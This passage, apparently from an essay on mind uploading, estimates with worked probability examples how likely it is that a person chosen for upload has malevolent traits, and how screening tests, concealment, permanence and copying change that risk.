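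In the third route, whoever controls the project uploads themselves. Nobody has data on this, and the advantage could be far larger than tenfold if the person had to deceive or destroy rivals to gain control. *What is malevolence?* suggests that some environments, such as the leadership of North Korea, may select so strongly for malevolence that its prevalence in the public barely matters. If we assume a thousandfold advantage, the odds formula gives a risk of 67% for a base rate of 0.2%, and 99% for a base rate of 6.2%. In such a case, refining the surveys of the public would be a waste of effort.

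Advantages at different stages of selection can also multiply. If people with the trait are three times as likely as others to volunteer, and three times as likely as other volunteers to win the place, their total advantage is ninefold and the risk is 9.9%. The second ratio has to hold among volunteers, because a figure measured in the whole population may already include some of the effect of volunteering, and multiplying by it would count that part twice.

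### What a test would do

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it clears. This example assumes a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90%, and a group of 100,000 people in which the trait occurs at the 1.2% base rate.

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 960 | 9,880 | 10,840 |
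| Pass the test | 240 | 88,920 | 89,160 |
| Total | 1,200 | 98,800 | 100,000 |

Of those who pass, 240 out of 89,160 have the trait, or 0.27%, so the test cuts the risk by more than three quarters. Of those who fail, 960 out of 10,840 have the trait, or about 9%, so about ten out of eleven rejected candidates don't have it. This happens with any rare trait, because a small error rate among the many people without it produces more false alarms than there are true cases.

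A project with many candidates could make the test stricter and accept even more false alarms. If a lower cut-off raised sensitivity to 95% but reduced specificity to 50% (both assumed), the project would turn away half of all harmless candidates, and the risk among those who passed would fall to 0.12%. A project with only five willing candidates would have too few left to choose from.

Nobody seems to have measured how well any test detects psychopathy in people competing for great power. The agreement between existing methods suggests that 80% is optimistic. Suppose the checklist were always right, a questionnaire correlated with it at 0.4, and both sets of scores were normally distributed. A questionnaire that failed the highest-scoring 10% of people would then have a specificity of about 90%, as in the example, but would catch only about 40% of the people in the top 1.2% on the checklist.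 The risk among those who passed would be 0.8%.

### When candidates hide the trait

Concealment mainly reduces sensitivity. If we assume it cuts sensitivity to 20%, 960 of the 1,200 people with the trait pass, along with the same 88,920 people without it. The risk among those who pass is then 1.07%, hardly lower than with no test.

Passing multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. This is 0.22 for the good test and 0.89 for the one that candidates can fool. These factors combine with the selection advantage:

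| Selection advantage (assumed) | No test | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.27% | 1.1% |
| Threefold | 3.5% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Tenfold | 10.8% | 2.6% | 9.7% |

The good test can make up for an advantage of up to about 4.5 times. A tested volunteer is therefore safer than an untested person drawn at random if the advantage is threefold, but not if it is tenfold. If candidates can fool the test, the random draw is safer in both cases.

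A single figure for sensitivity also may not show which people with the trait pass the test. Suppose a quarter of people with the trait have good self-control and lie well, and the test catches only a fifth of them but all of the others with the trait. Its sensitivity is still 80%, because it catches 60 of the 300 skilled liars and all 900 of the rest. But the 240 people with the trait who pass are all skilled liars. The chance of copying such a person falls only from 0.30% to 0.27%, so the test barely reduces the risk from the most dangerous group.

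A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors were independent, two good tests in a row would reduce the risk from 1.2% to 0.06%. But someone who charmed one interviewer would probably charm the next, so a second interview would reduce the risk by much less. Confidential talks with former subordinates would be a better second test.

### Why 1% may be too much

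A company can probably cope with a 1% risk of hiring a bad manager, because it can limit the harm by supervising managers and dismissing the bad ones. Expected harm is the chance of a bad choice multiplied by the harm that follows. Suppose a bad manager costs $1 million. The good test lowers the risk by 0.93 percentage points, so it saves about $9,300 per appointment on average, which might not cover the cost of thorough interviews and the loss of good applicants. If a bad upload would lead to a million deaths, the same test would prevent 9,300 deaths per upload on average, which would justify almost any spending on it. Both harm figures are assumptions, and they account for the entire difference between the two conclusions.

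Permanence increases the harm a bad leader can do. Suppose the leader does the same damage every year, and others have a fixed chance of removing them at the end of each year. The leader lasts two years on average if that chance is 50%, and a hundred years if it is 1%. A copy that doesn't age and that nobody can switch off has no expected end date.

Copying also concentrates the risk. One hundred powerful positions could be filled by different people, each picked at random, or by copies of one person picked the same way. At a prevalence of 1.2%, the expected number of bad office-holders is 1.2 in both cases. With different people, there is a 70% chance that at least one is bad, but almost no chance that more than a handful are, and the others can restrain them. With copies, there is a 98.8% chance that none are bad and a 1.2% chance that all 100 are.

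Which option is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of bad people. If a few bad people do little damage while the majority are decent, copying many different people is much safer. If a single bad person could cause a catastrophe, perhaps by releasing a weapon, copying one person is safer because it is much less likely to include anyone bad.

Whether uploading anyone is worth the risk depends on the possible benefits too. Suppose a decent template would do good worth *B* and a bad one harm worth *H*. Copying someone is better on average than copying nobody if

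*H* / *B* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

At a risk of 1.2%, the right-hand side is 82, so the harm could be up to 82 times the benefit. The limit rises to about 370 at 0.27% and falls to 8 at 10.8%. Surveys can't measure *H* / *B*. Estimates might range from 2, for someone who imagines a selfish but fairly lazy ruler, to millions, for someone who imagines endless torture. People who agree on every prevalence figure could therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead.

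### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation sorts everyone into two groups, though dark traits are a matter of degree. In the British household survey, for every person who reached the threshold of 13, nearly three fell short by two points or less. If we assume that each person who fell just short would do a third as much harm as someone who reached the threshold, they would add almost as much expected harm as the group the calculation counts.

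Power might also change people who were decent when the project tested them. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that power tends to corrupt, although Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out that it does not corrupt everyone equally. The Stanford experimenters picked the 24 of 75 applicants who seemed most stable and mature, but still stopped the study after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. Critics point out that the instructions to the guards practically licensed the abuse, so the study is weak evidence about power itself, but it is still a reason not to rely on an interview beforehand.

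Other people would do harm without changing. They include fanatics with ordinary scores, and people who care about family and friends but not about strangers or animals.

If a share *c* of people without dark traits would do great harm for any of these reasons, the total risk becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *c* is 0.1% (an assumption), the good test cuts the total risk from 1.3% to 0.4%. If *c* is 5%, it cuts the risk only from 6.1% to 5.3%, and most of the risk comes from people who passed honestly. Psychologists have spent decades estimating *p*, but nobody has measured *c* for anything like the power an upload could have.
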